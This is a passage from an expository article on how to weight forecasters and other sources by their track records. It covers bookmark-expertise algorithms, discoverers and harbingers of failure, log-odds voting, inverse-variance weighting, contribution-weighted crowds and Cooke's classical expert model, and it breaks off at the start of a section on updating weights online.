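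1. Make a table with a row for each user and a column for each page. If a user saved a page, the entry is one plus the number of people who saved it later. The first of 100 people gets 100 and the last gets 1.
2. Replace each entry with its square root, so that these two people get 10 and 1.
3. Give every page a quality score of 1.
4. Calculate each user's expertise by multiplying the user's credit for each page by the page's quality and adding up the results.
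5. Calculate each page's quality by multiplying each user's credit for it by that user's expertise and adding up the results.
6. Rescale both sets of scores, and repeat steps 4 and 5 for a fixed number of rounds.

The square root keeps one lucky bookmark from outweighing a good record. Suppose one user was first to save a single page that 400 people saved, and another was first to save ten pages that 25 people each saved. They would start with 400 and 250 points without the square root, but they start with 20 and 50 with it. Noll and colleagues say that any function would work if it rises with the number of followers and doesn't get steeper, and they chose the square root for their experiments.

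In a small example of what the repeated rounds do, Ann, Ben and Cal save one page, in that order, and Cal alone saves a second.

| User | Credit, first page | Credit, second page | Expertise, round 1 | Expertise, round 2 (before rescaling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1.73 | 0 | 1.73 | 12.1 |
| Ben | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 | 9.9 |
| Cal | 1 | 1 | 2 | 9 |

Cal leads after the first round because he saved two pages. But these scores give the first page a quality of 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 and the second only 2, so in the second round Ann takes the lead and Cal drops to last. Further rounds don't change the order. The only "outcome" the calculation uses is that other people saved the page too, not any outside fact, and people the algorithm already rates highly count for more.

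To test SPEAR, Noll and colleagues collected about 2.2 million bookmarks by 515,000 users under 50 tags. They had no list of the real experts, so they added several types of artificial experts and spammers to the data, with 20 users of each type for each tag. The three types of expert were "geeks", who saved many popular pages early, "veterans", who did the same with half as many pages, and "newcomers", who saved as many pages as veterans but at random times. Among the spammers, "flooders" saved huge numbers of pages late, "promoters" mostly saved their own pages, and "trojans" behaved like ordinary users but slipped in a few links of their own.

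SPEAR generally ranked geeks above veterans and veterans above newcomers. A simple count of bookmarks couldn't separate veterans from newcomers, and neither could HITS, an older algorithm that uses the same mutual scoring but ignores dates. The simple count put all the spammers near the top. HITS pushed down only the promoters, while SPEAR pushed down all three types of spammer and left no trojan in the top 100 for the three tags the researchers examined closely.

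This evidence is weaker than it looks. Veterans and newcomers differed mainly in when they saved pages, and SPEAR was the only one of the three methods that used timing, so it was almost certain to do better. The results show that the algorithm finds early savers of popular pages, but not that these people know more about photography. The checks on real users were small. For example, SPEAR's top two users for JavaScript programming were professional developers. Under the tag "mortgage", 30 of the 50 most active users were spammers. SPEAR removed them from the top 50, but so did HITS, which doesn't use dates.

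### Allowing for luck

SPEAR adds up credit without asking how much of it a user would have earned by chance. Someone who saves thousands of pages will be early on a few popular ones without any skill. Medo and colleagues correct for this. They count a *discovery* when a user is among the first five people to choose an item that ends up in the most popular 1%. They then suppose that every choice by every user has the same chance p of being a discovery, where p is the total number of discoveries divided by the total number of choices. If this is true, the chance that a user with k choices makes at least d discoveries is the upper tail of a binomial distribution:

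P = Σ C(k, n) pⁿ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁿ, summed from n = d to n = k

Surprisal = −ln P

C(k, n) is the number of ways of picking n choices out of k. Suppose p is 0.5%. A user who makes 20 choices would be expected to make 0.1 discoveries by chance. The probability of making at least three is about 0.00013, so three discoveries give a surprisal of 8.9. A user who makes 400 choices would be expected to make two, and the probability of at least three is 0.32, so three discoveries give a surprisal of only 1.1. SPEAR could well rank the user with 400 choices higher, since the other 397 choices would earn some credit too.

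Even a surprisal of 8.9 is not conclusive when there are many users. Among 100,000 people with 20 choices each, about 13 would reach it by luck. Medo and colleagues therefore use a bootstrap, simulating the whole community as if nobody had any skill. They draw a random number of discoveries for each user, record the highest surprisal, repeat this 10,000 times and average the maximums. Only users above that average count as *discoverers*. The threshold was close to 10 in both main datasets, so the user with three discoveries in 20 choices would narrowly miss it.

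The first dataset contained favourable DVD reviews by 406,275 Amazon users, and the second contained the bookmarks of 107,810 Delicious users. The method identified 49 discoverers on Amazon (0.01% of users) and 525 on Delicious (0.49%). The best Amazon reviewer had made 59 discoveries, compared with about one expected by chance. The researchers found the same pattern in four other datasets, including film ratings on Netflix and the keywords that online retailers attach to their products. The discoveries were generally spread over time, so they can't be explained by these users having joined early, when there was less competition.

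Surprisal measures the strength of the evidence for skill, not the amount of skill. The top Delicious user made 195 discoveries in 3,556 bookmarks, a rate of 5.5%, and had a surprisal of 128. The user in 19th place made 21 discoveries in 75 bookmarks, a rate of 28%, but had a surprisal of only 48 because the record was much shorter. Using surprisal directly as a weight would give more influence to the first user, whose next bookmark was probably much less likely to be a discovery. It makes more sense to use surprisal to decide who has shown any skill, and to estimate the amount of skill separately.

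### Whether early success continues

A record of discoveries is useful only if it helps predict how the next item will do. Medo and colleagues tested this by calculating surprisal from one stretch of data, then taking new items that only one person had chosen so far and following them for the next 100 days. On Amazon, items chosen by a user with a surprisal of at least 10 became 10.0 times as popular as items chosen by a user with a surprisal of zero. On Delicious, they became 6.1 times as popular. These are large differences for predictions based on little more than a single endorsement.

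*The wisdom of the few* (Mariani, Gimenez and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to credit card purchases across a whole country. It identified discoverers from 18 months of purchases in shops and restaurants, then tested them on places that opened in the following 12 months. A place counted as successful if it was in the top 10% for number of customers among places of its type that opened in the same month. Restaurants and food stores that discoverers visited early were much more likely to succeed. For clothing stores, discoverers predicted success about as well as people who travelled widely. Discoverers for different types of shop overlapped little, so a good record with restaurants would be little reason to trust someone's taste in clothing stores.

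The main evidence on the other side comes from Digg, a news site where users voted on stories. About 1% of submissions won enough votes within 24 hours to reach the front page. In *Are Friends Overrated?*, Doerr, Blenn and colleagues (2013) followed the votes of all registered users for two months in 2009. On average, users reacted to only 11.9% of content before it was promoted, and the researchers found no one who consistently spotted popular stories early. Users with many friends were no better at it, nor were users who had submitted successful stories.

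A record of successes can also overstate a person's judgement. On Digg, the most successful 2% of users submitted nearly 98% of the stories that became popular. On average, 23% of their submissions succeeded, against about 1% on the site as a whole. But Doerr and colleagues had picked this group because of its successes, and its membership changed substantially from one month or quarter to the next. They concluded that these users had been in the right place at the right time.

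Part of the disagreement may come from the methods. On Amazon, only one user in 8,000 was a discoverer, and Doerr and colleagues don't describe testing each user's record against chance, so they could have missed a group that small. Differences between the sites also matter. New stories replaced everything on Digg's front page within about three hours, and whether a story took off depended heavily on who was online at the time. A DVD stays on sale for years, which gives its quality time to affect its popularity. Early success seems to last in some settings and not in others, so anyone who wants to reward it should first check that it lasts in theirs.

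### Customers who pick failures

Some people are consistently early and wrong. In *Harbingers of Failure*, Anderson, Lin and colleagues (2015) studied more than ten million purchases made by 127,925 loyalty-card customers at a chain of American convenience stores. They counted a new product as a failure if the stores stopped selling it within three years, and 60% of the 8,809 new products failed.

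The researchers first took products launched between November 2003 and July 2004, and worked out what share of each customer's early purchases had failed. They sorted customers with at least two such purchases into four groups. Then they took products launched in the following year and tested whether sales to each group in the first 15 weeks predicted survival:

| Share of the customer's earlier picks that failed | Customers | Change in chance of survival per extra sale |
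|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 8,151 | +1.1 points |
| 25–50% | 4,692 | +0.2 points |
| 50–67% | 10,105 | −0.7 points |
| Over 67% | 6,515 | −2.6 points |

Only the first and last of these effects are statistically significant. This is roughly what one would expect, since a customer whose picks fail 60% of the time does no worse than someone picking new products at random. An extra sale to any customer, regardless of group, raised the chance of survival by only 0.1 points. When the researchers controlled for price, category and other product features, the effect for the last group shrank to −1.7 points but remained significant.

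Repeat purchases were an even worse sign. Anderson and colleagues combined the last two groups under the name "harbingers". If harbingers' share of a product's early sales rises from 25% to 50% while total sales stay the same, the product's predicted chance of survival falls by about 31%. If the harbingers are people who bought failed products at least three times, it falls by 56%.

The gain in accuracy is more modest than these figures suggest. On 1,213 products that the researchers held back, predicting that every product would fail was right 54.1% of the time. A model that used total early sales was right 55.0% of the time, and one that separated the groups was right 61.4% of the time. The second model made about 78 more correct predictions than the first, which is valuable to a retailer because keeping a failing product on the shelf is expensive. But a retailer could not have made these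 predictions at the time, since it takes three years to find out which products have failed.

Anderson and colleagues think harbingers have unusual tastes. Customers in the last group also bought 9% more niche products than those in the first group, counting only products on sale before the study. When the researchers identified harbingers by their purchases of these niche products instead of past failures, they predicted new failures about equally well.

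Simester, Tucker and Yang (2019), in *The Surprising Breadth of Harbingers of Failure*, found that whole zip codes show the same pattern. Households in "harbinger" zip codes also bought unpopular products from a second retailer. That retailer sold clothing, according to the American Marketing Association's *Where Your Customers Live Can Predict Product Success*, so the effect extends beyond groceries and toiletries. These households also gave money to congressional candidates who were less likely to win, and house prices in their areas rose more slowly than in neighbouring ones. In the credit card data, by contrast, the discoverers were mostly different people for each type of shop. Unusual taste may carry over between subjects more easily than good judgement does, though the two studies are too different to settle this.

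### Negative weights

If some people's endorsements predict failure, those endorsements should get a negative weight, meaning that they lower the combined estimate. Ignoring these people would give them a weight of zero. Suppose 40% of new products survive, and a group of customers buys 10% of the products that survive and 15% of those that fail. A purchase by this group multiplies the odds of survival by 10/15, which lowers the chance from 40% to 31%. If the group bought 10% of both, a purchase would leave the chance at 40%, and the right weight would be zero. Anderson and colleagues found that their model became less accurate when they gave harbingers zero weight by leaving them out.

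Negative weights do not work well in a plain weighted average of probabilities. With weights of 1.5 on a source that says 90% and −0.5 on one that says 10%, the average is 130%. Averaging the log-odds with the same weights gives 98.8%, and this method always gives a valid probability. The model in *Harbingers of Failure* also works in log-odds. But 98.8% is still very confident for two opinions, one from a source with a bad record, so large negative weights need strong evidence.

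A negative weight also depends on which other sources are in the combination. The harbingers' effect of −2.6 points comes from comparing products with the same sales to everyone else. It doesn't show that sales to harbingers would be a bad sign on their own. If the retailer could see only total sales, more sales would still be a good sign.

The evidence supports negative weights for groups much better than for individuals. A customer could enter the study with only two early purchases. If each had an even chance of failing, a quarter of such customers would land in the worst group by luck. That matters little when a retailer adds up the purchases of thousands of people, but two bad picks are too little evidence for betting against one person. There should also be a reason to expect the errors to continue in the same direction. For shoppers, unusual taste is a plausible reason. A careless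 forecaster is more likely to be wrong at random and should get a weight near zero. If sources know their weights, one with a negative weight can also lower an item's score by endorsing it.

### What early credit may be rewarding

In the bookmark and purchase studies, success means popularity, which may have little to do with quality. Medo and colleagues examined this in their simulation. When 400 of the 4,000 users chose items for quality, they filled 95% of the top 50 places in a ranking by surprisal, even though quality and popularity were far from perfectly matched. An algorithm like HITS, which ignores dates, did barely better than a random ranking. The users who followed the crowd discovered some popular but poor items, but these discoveries were spread over so many people that hardly anyone built up a high surprisal.

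In the same simulation, the method stops working when very few users choose for quality, because popular items are then often poor, the good judges ignore them, and almost nobody qualifies as a discoverer. So the method needs a community that already responds to quality to some extent. It also misses most of the good judges, identifying ten or fewer when there were 600 quality-driven users. And the simulation assumes that early users choose early because they recognise quality. If real discoverers are good at anticipating fashion instead, their records would look the same.

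Early backers may also cause the success for which they get credit. *Predicting Popularity of Twitter Accounts through the Discovery of Link-Propagating Early Adopters* (2015) counts a user as a good early adopter if followers often copy the user's choice of accounts to follow. This method can't distinguish predicting popularity from causing it, so a celebrity with devoted fans would qualify without any foresight. On Digg, Doerr and colleagues found that for about 54% of the stories that reached the front page, most of the votes up to that point came from the submitter's network of friends. Reaching the front page then brought in many more votes, so a group of loyal friends could produce a "success" and also be among its early backers.

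This hardly matters to someone who only wants to predict sales. *Predictability of Popularity* (2016) includes the popularity and activity of early adopters among its predictors because they might reflect influence. But giving credit for influence makes the weights worse for finding out which papers are sound or which products are good.

The available checks suggest that discoverers' success is not mainly due to their influence on others. On Yelp, a site for reviewing local businesses, Medo and colleagues compared the 100 users with the highest surprisal with the 100 who had the most friends. Only one person was on both lists, and that person's surprisal was low enough that it could be luck. In the credit card data, Mariani and colleagues looked at the people with the most phone contacts. When one of them was among a restaurant's first ten customers, its chance of success was 13.6%, against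 a baseline of 11.4%. For clothing stores there was practically no difference (12.9% against 12.8%). However, people can also influence strangers, for example through an early Amazon review. A minority of Amazon's high-surprisal users also belonged to a programme that gave them products before release, so some of their earliness came from this access rather than skill.

A source can also be early on everything, and SPEAR has no defence against this because it only adds credit. A program that saved every new page as soon as it appeared would have the largest entry in every column of the table, so it would rank first. Noll correctly told Communications of the ACM that spammers "cannot fake" the time of a bookmark, but this strategy works with accurate times.

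Surprisal is better protected, but only if the average item has fewer than five users, and one of its own datasets doesn't meet that condition. A program that chose every item first would make a discovery 1% of the time, because 1% of items count as popular. Medo and colleagues point out that this earns no credit as long as the chance rate p is above 1%. Each popular item yields five discoveries, so p equals 5% divided by the average number of users per item. On Delicious the average was 3.8, so p was about 1.3% and the program would have done worse than chance. On Amazon the average was 9.4 and p was about 0.5%, so a program that praised every DVD first would have made discoveries at about twice the chance rate. Over 76,205 items, that would have put it far above the threshold for a discoverer.

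The remedy is to compare early picks with other early picks. Mariani and colleagues do this when they test their groups. They take the share of places a group visited early that became successful, and divide it by the share for all places that had attracted enough customers to be compared. Someone who visited every new restaurant first would then score about the same as the baseline. Probability forecasts under a proper score don't have this problem, because a source that gives everything a 95% chance on the first day loses heavily on each event that doesn't happen.

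## Converting records into weights

Once the sources have comparable records, the next step is to decide how much more weight a better record should earn. The formula depends on whether the sources supply yes/no votes, numbers, probabilities or ranges. The formulas below assume each record is long enough to show the source's true accuracy. Shorter records need shrinkage, which pulls each estimate of skill towards the group average.

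### Yes/no votes

Suppose several sources vote on whether a storm will hit, and a source's past votes were right with frequency p. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, looked for the rule that such a group should use. The answer is a weighted vote in which each source has the weight

w = ln(p / (1 − p))

Each source's weight is the log-odds that the source is right. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) lists the assumptions under which no other rule makes fewer mistakes: the sources err independently, yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and whoever sets the weights knows each source's probability of being right.

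The derivation is short. A source that is right 90% of the time says yes with probability 0.9 if the storm is coming and 0.1 if it isn't. Its yes therefore multiplies the odds of a hit by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and its no divides them by 9. Because the sources are independent, their factors multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

ln(odds of a hit) = sum of w over the yes votes − sum of w over the no votes

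Yes is the better answer whenever this sum is positive. If hits are rarer than misses, the sum also includes the logarithm of the prior odds. When 10% of storms hit, that term is −2.20, so a yes from a source that is right 90% of the time only brings the odds to even.

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker sources have a combined weight of 2.03, so they can't outvote the stronger one, but six have a combined weight of 2.43 and can. When five weaker sources disagree with the stronger one, the stronger one is still right 54% of the time. When six disagree, it is right 44% of the time. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero. One that is right 40% of the time has a weight of −0.41, because reversing its votes would make it right 60% of the time.

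Under the log-odds rule, differences in skill matter only when they are large enough to change who wins a vote. Nitzan and Paroush's first example is a firm run by the heads of its production, marketing and personnel departments. If one of them is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, a simple majority is right 79% of the time. Under the log-odds rule, the first one decides alone, so the firm is right 90% of the time. If the figures are 80%, 70% and 65%, the weights are 1.39, 0.85 and 0.62, and any two managers outvote the third. The rule is then the same as a simple majority, which is right 81% of the time.

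Weighting helps most when skill varies a lot. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is optimal when all sources are equally accurate. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) shows that, for sources only slightly better than chance, the advantage of log-odds weights grows with the variance of their accuracies. Berend and Kontorovich measure a group's strength by adding up (p − ½)w over its members, and prove that the chance of a wrong decision is small only if this total is large. A 90% source adds 0.88 to the total, about 22 times the 0.04 that a 60% source adds, although its vote weighs only about five and a half times as much.

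The formula also gives infinite weight to a source with a perfect record. For uncertain records, Berend and Kontorovich analyse the simpler weight p − ½, with p estimated from the record. This weight is never infinite, but it gives a very good source less influence. The 90% source would have a weight of 0.4 and the 60% sources 0.1 each, so five of them would now outweigh it.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail. If five 60% sources all repeat the same news report, the formula gives them 2.03 between them when they deserve 0.41. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek each predicted movements in share prices. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, three sources are worth

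3 / (1 + 2ρ)

independent ones. The correlation was 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, against the 64.9% that independent models of the same accuracy would have achieved. That second figure implies that a single model was right about 60% of the time, so the vote added nothing.

Weighting judges by accuracy does little to correct for errors they share. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI models as judges and found that together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. On one dataset, their majority vote was 22 percentage points less accurate than that of independent judges should have been, and weighting each judge by its accuracy recovered 0.2 points. Weights that accounted for shared errors closed about a fifth of the gap on another dataset but did worse than an unweighted majority on a third.

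### Numerical estimates

For estimates of a quantity, such as rainfall in millimetres, the usual measure of skill is the variance of a source's past errors, σ². If the sources are unbiased and their errors are independent, the weights that minimise the variance of the combined error are

wᵢ = (1/σᵢ²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + … + 1/σₘ²)

Suppose model A has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 mm and model B of 20 mm. The weights are 80% and 20%, and the combination has a typical error of 8.9 mm. The equal-weight average has a typical error of 11.2 mm, which is worse than using A alone.

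When errors are correlated, the best weight on A is

w = (σ_B² − ρσ_Aσ_B) / (σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

and B gets the rest. If A forecasts 100 mm and B forecasts 130 mm, the results are:

| Correlation of errors | Weight on A | Weight on B | Combined forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 106 mm | 8.9 mm |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 103 mm | 9.8 mm |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 100 mm | 10.0 mm |
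| 0.8 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 90 mm | 8.9 mm |

B's weight turns negative when the correlation exceeds the ratio of A's typical error to B's, here 10/20. The combined forecast then lies outside the range of the two models. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) explains why this can make sense. Highly correlated models usually miss in the same direction, and the less accurate one misses by more. If B is above A, both are probably too high, and the gap between them indicates how far to correct A. B is therefore useful despite its poor forecast, much as purchases by customers who pick failures help to predict which products will survive.

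These weights are very sensitive to estimation mistakes, however. Suppose the errors have a correlation of 0.95 and typical sizes of 10 mm and 11 mm. The best weights are then 1.38 and −0.38. If the true sizes were equal, the best weights would be a half each, so a 10% mistake in estimating one size can shift each weight by almost 0.9. Even the correct weights only reduce the typical error from 10 mm to 9.9 mm.

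For this reason many forecasters ignore correlations. Bates and Granger suggested weighting sources by the inverse of their past squared errors alone, and *Forecast combinations* reports that large follow-up studies found this worked better than allowing for correlation. Another common compromise is to set negative weights to zero. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) shows that banning negative weights is equivalent to lowering some estimated variances and covariances, which is reasonable if high estimates are partly noise. Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary limit and choose the limit from the data instead. On the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, their method could improve on equal weights by more than 10% for inflation and more than 20% for unemployment.

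Even well-chosen weights can leave the combined figure too cautious, as in the earlier example of two sources that saw different coin flips. Satopää and Ungar (2015), in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts*, prove that if each source's forecasts are reliable, any weighted average of different forecasts (with positive weights that add up to one) stays too close to the long-run average of the outcome. The correction is to move the combined figure further from that long-run average, which isn't always towards the nearer of 0% and 100%. If it rains on 20% of days and the sources average 30%, the better forecast is higher than 30%. Log-odds votes avoid this problem because their weights don't have to add up to one. For example, when five independent sources that are each right 60% of the time all agree, they are right 88% of the time.

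### Contribution to the crowd

Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, base weights on how much each source improves the crowd's forecast. Their contribution-weighted model, for probability forecasts, works as follows:

1. Average everyone's forecasts on each resolved question and score the result. Budescu and Chen use a scale from 0 to 100, which for yes/no questions equals 100 × (1 − Brier score).
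2. Leave out one source, average the rest and score that too.
3. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the differences over all the questions the source answered. This is its contribution score.
4. Drop every source whose contribution score is zero or negative.
5. Weight the others in proportion to their contribution scores.

A source can be accurate and still contribute nothing. Suppose five sources forecast whether each of two storms will hit, and only the first does. Dana and three others give identical forecasts, and Eli disagrees with them.

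| Source | First storm (hits) | Second storm (misses) | Own Brier score | Crowd's Brier score without the source | Contribution score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, and each of three others | 90% | 60% | 0.185 | 0.1806 | −0.04 |
| Eli | 60% | 50% | 0.205 | 0.1850 | +0.40 |

The five together average 84% and 58%, for a Brier score of 0.181. Dana is more accurate than Eli, but the crowd does slightly better without her, because three others still say the same thing and Eli's view counts for more. The crowd does worse without Eli. A rule based on individual accuracy would favour Dana, but the contribution-weighted model drops her.

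The model needs many positive contributors to work well. In the example, Eli is the only one, so he would get all the weight, and the combination would score 0.205, worse than the plain average. This happens because a contribution score measures what a source adds to the existing crowd, not how the source would perform without the rest of it.

Budescu and Chen tested contribution weighting on a public forecasting website, where 1,233 volunteers had given probabilities for 104 events by January 2012. They calculated contribution scores for the 420 people who had answered at least ten questions, and 220 of them had positive scores. To avoid judging the weights on the data that produced them, they left out each event in turn, set the weights from the other events and forecast the one left out.

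| Rule | Average score (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, weighted equally | 86.46 |
| All 420, weighted equally | 83.73 |
| All 1,233, weighted equally | 83.62 |
| Best 220 by own past score, weighted by that score | 80.07 |
| All 420, weighted by own past score | 77.35 |

The contribution-weighted model closed about 28% of the gap between the plain average of the 420 participants and a perfect score. Dropping the non-contributors accounted for 60% of that gain, and weighting the others unequally accounted for the rest. When Budescu and Chen used a logarithmic score instead, the improvement was only 7%.

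The poor results for weights based on a person's own score are harder to interpret. Even someone who always answers 50% gets 75 on this scale, so weights proportional to scores would have been almost equal and could hardly have done so much worse than the plain average. The formula must have made weights rise more steeply with scores, so the results are stronger evidence against that formula than against using individual records in general.

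A second test kept events in order, which made it closer to real use. Budescu and Chen forecast 90 new events, updating the weights after each outcome. The model scored 87.90 against 83.56 for the plain average, and did better on 71 of the 90 events. It did worse than the plain average on economic questions, scoring 78.59 against 83.73.

They also applied the model to the European Central Bank's survey, where the same professionals forecast inflation and growth every quarter. For inflation, the model scored 60.97 against 57.86 for the plain average. Of the 76 regular forecasters, 15 scored worse on their own than an even spread of probability over every outcome, yet had positive contributions on average. These forecasters tended to do well in some periods, when they noticed something the others missed. For growth, neither the model nor the plain average beat the even spread, so the forecasts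 contained little knowledge that weighting could use.

### Cooke's classical model

For some questions, such as how much a particular ice sheet will add to sea level, nobody has a long forecasting record. In the classical model, developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, an analyst creates a record by asking experts test questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers or will learn them, but the experts don't know them. For each quantity, experts usually give three values, which they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

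These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. The *calibration score* measures how well the expert's results fit that pattern. If sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range k, pₖ is the share that should have, and N is the number of test questions, then

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The score is the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. Roughly, it is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

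An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the *information score* rewards narrow ones. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. If rₖ is the share of this interval that range k takes up, the information score is Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ), averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to

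calibration score × information score

as long as the calibration score is above a cut-off, and zero otherwise. The analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one whose combined forecast does best on the test questions by the same two scores.

Suppose two experts answer 20 test questions, each with an interval from 0 to 100 and a middle value of 50:

| Expert | True answers in the four ranges (ideal: 1, 9, 9, 1) | Calibration | 5% and 95% values | Information | Product |
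|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 0.62 | 30 and 70 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Overconfident | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 45 and 55 | 1.76 | 0.011 |

The overconfident expert misses twice as often, and her calibration score is about a hundred times lower. Her information score is only about three times higher, so the cautious expert gets 97% of the weight even without a cut-off. Calibration usually affects the weights more than information does. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) reports that 75% of 453 experts in 45 published studies had calibration scores below 0.05, and that the method typically puts most of the weight on one or two people.

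Early evaluations favoured Cooke's classical method, but they scored the weights on the same test questions that had produced them. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) adds that these evaluations also used the method's own scores as the measure of success. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Clemen removed one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it and used them to forecast the missing answer. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later repeated the exercise on larger sets of studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

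Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, replied that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. In his example, one expert says that a coin has an 80% chance of landing heads and another says 20%. After five heads and five tails, both deserve equal weight, and the combined forecast is 50%. If the analyst removes one of the tails, the first expert has the better record on the remaining tosses and gets four times the weight. The combined forecast for the removed toss is then 68% heads, although it landed tails. Removing a head causes the opposite mistake. The objection is sound, because weights based on such a small lead would move the forecast away from the outcome half the time on fresh tosses, but do so every time in this test.

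Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore removed larger groups of questions. For each of 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, they set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the combination on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favourable to Cooke's weights would be about 0.001. When they averaged over splits of all sizes and added 40 older studies, Cooke's weights did better in 54 of 73.

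On the questions used to set the weights, weighting by track record scored 3.4 times as high as equal weighting on the product of calibration and information. On unseen questions, it scored only 1.4 times as high. Its calibration score was about 75% of that for equal weighting, but its ranges were so much more informative that its combined score was still higher. Someone who mainly wants ranges that contain the truth as often as they should might still prefer the equal-weight average.

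Cooke is also judging his own method by his own measure, but Colson and Cooke cite one result that avoids this problem. Eggstaff and colleagues compared medians on unseen questions, and the median from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth 74% of the time. That figure covers 75 million predictions, but they came from only 62 studies, so they are far from independent.

Clemen also asked whether the method encourages experts to answer each question honestly. The calibration score isn't proper in the usual sense. An expert whose wide ranges contain all 20 answers, ten on each side of the middle value, scores 0.24. She could raise this to 1 by deliberately misplacing two ranges, one too high and one too low. Colson and Cooke answer that the combined score rewards honesty in the long run, over large sets of questions. They reject adding up Brier scores because an expert who always says 50% for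 heads gets the same total whether 100 tosses produce 50 heads or 100. But that expert would score worse than anyone who had noticed the coin was biased, and weights should depend on how experts compare with each other.

Another concern is the number of test questions, which ranged from 7 to 17 in the 33 studies. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Bolger and Rowe, who argue that ten questions are too few and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments. Calleo points out that test questions often share a cause, such as a worldwide rise in political violence that affects the answers for every region. In three studies, 18 to 21 questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. The standard formula then underrates good experts. In simulations with strong dependence, up to 68% of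 perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have.

Correcting for this did not improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations, because the right people still got most of the weight without it. The cut-off mattered more. Weighting without a cut-off reduced errors on new questions by 13–19% compared with equal weights. With an optimised cut-off, one or two experts got almost all the weight, and there was little or no gain.

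### Choosing a few sources and weighting them equally

A simpler rule is to rank the sources by any of the scores above, keep the best few and average them equally. Budescu and Chen cite work by Mannes, Soll and Larrick suggesting that three to six well-chosen people can do as well as the whole crowd. Selecting superforecasters applies the same idea by giving everyone else a weight of zero.

The best number of sources to average depends on how quickly their quality falls off. If errors are independent and unbiased, adding a source to an equal average of k sources helps as long as its error variance is less than (2 + 1/k) times the group's average variance. The second source can have up to three times the variance of the first, and later ones can have a little over twice the group's average. Model B has four times A's variance, which is why the plain average of the two was worse than A alone.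 Shared errors make extra sources less useful, so a source that differs from the group may be a better addition than a slightly more accurate one that doesn't. *Another look at forecast trimming for combinations* (2022) selects forecasts for their robustness and diversity as well as their accuracy.

For yes/no votes, a simple majority among the most competent sources is sometimes exactly optimal. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives when log-odds weighting reduces to this rule. If five sources are right 90%, 90%, 85%, 55% and 55% of the time, their log-odds weights let any two of the first three outvote the other three sources combined, so the last two never affect the result.

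In the European Central Bank data, Budescu and Chen got their best inflation forecasts by averaging the six top contributors equally. This scored 62.57, compared with 61.62 when they weighted the same six by contribution and 60.97 when they weighted all the positive contributors. With fewer than three people, the forecasts were worse than the plain average of everyone. They chose six by trying every group size on the same data, so a forecaster who had to choose the size in advance would probably have done a little worse. But the result fits their first test, in which most of the gain came from deciding whom to include.

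### What data each rule needs

| Rule | What sources supply | What the record must contain | Does it allow for shared errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds vote | Yes/no votes | Share of each source's votes that were right | No |
| Inverse-variance weights | Numbers | Size of each source's past errors | No |
| Weights with correlations | Numbers | Past errors of every pair of sources on the same questions | Yes, if the estimates are good |
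| Contribution-weighted model | Probabilities | The crowd's forecasts on every question the source answered | Partly |
| Classical model | Ranges | Answers to a set of test questions | No |
| Best few, weighted equally | Any of these | Enough to rank the sources | Only if the ranking does |

The methods' data requirements differ most when there are many sources with patchy records. For 50 sources, inverse-variance weights require 50 estimates, while weights that also account for correlations require 1,275. On the website that Budescu and Chen studied, the more active volunteers, 420 in all, answered an average of 23 of the 104 questions. If they had picked questions at random, any two of them would have had about five in common, far too few to estimate a correlation. A contribution score doesn't require any given pair to have answered the same questions, because it compares each person with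 whoever else answered each question.

The classical model doesn't need past forecasts, but someone has to write test questions that resemble the real one. This is easier for an engineer who can look up measurements the experts haven't seen than for someone asking about an unprecedented event.

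## Updating weights when outcomes arrive late

The rules so far set weights from a finished record, but real outcomes arrive one at a time, and the next forecast is often due before the last few outcomes are known. Computer scientists have studied this problem since the late 1980s in a field called prediction with expert advice, where an "expert" can be any source, good or bad.

Its standard rule starts every source with the same weight. After each outcome, the rule updates every source's weight:

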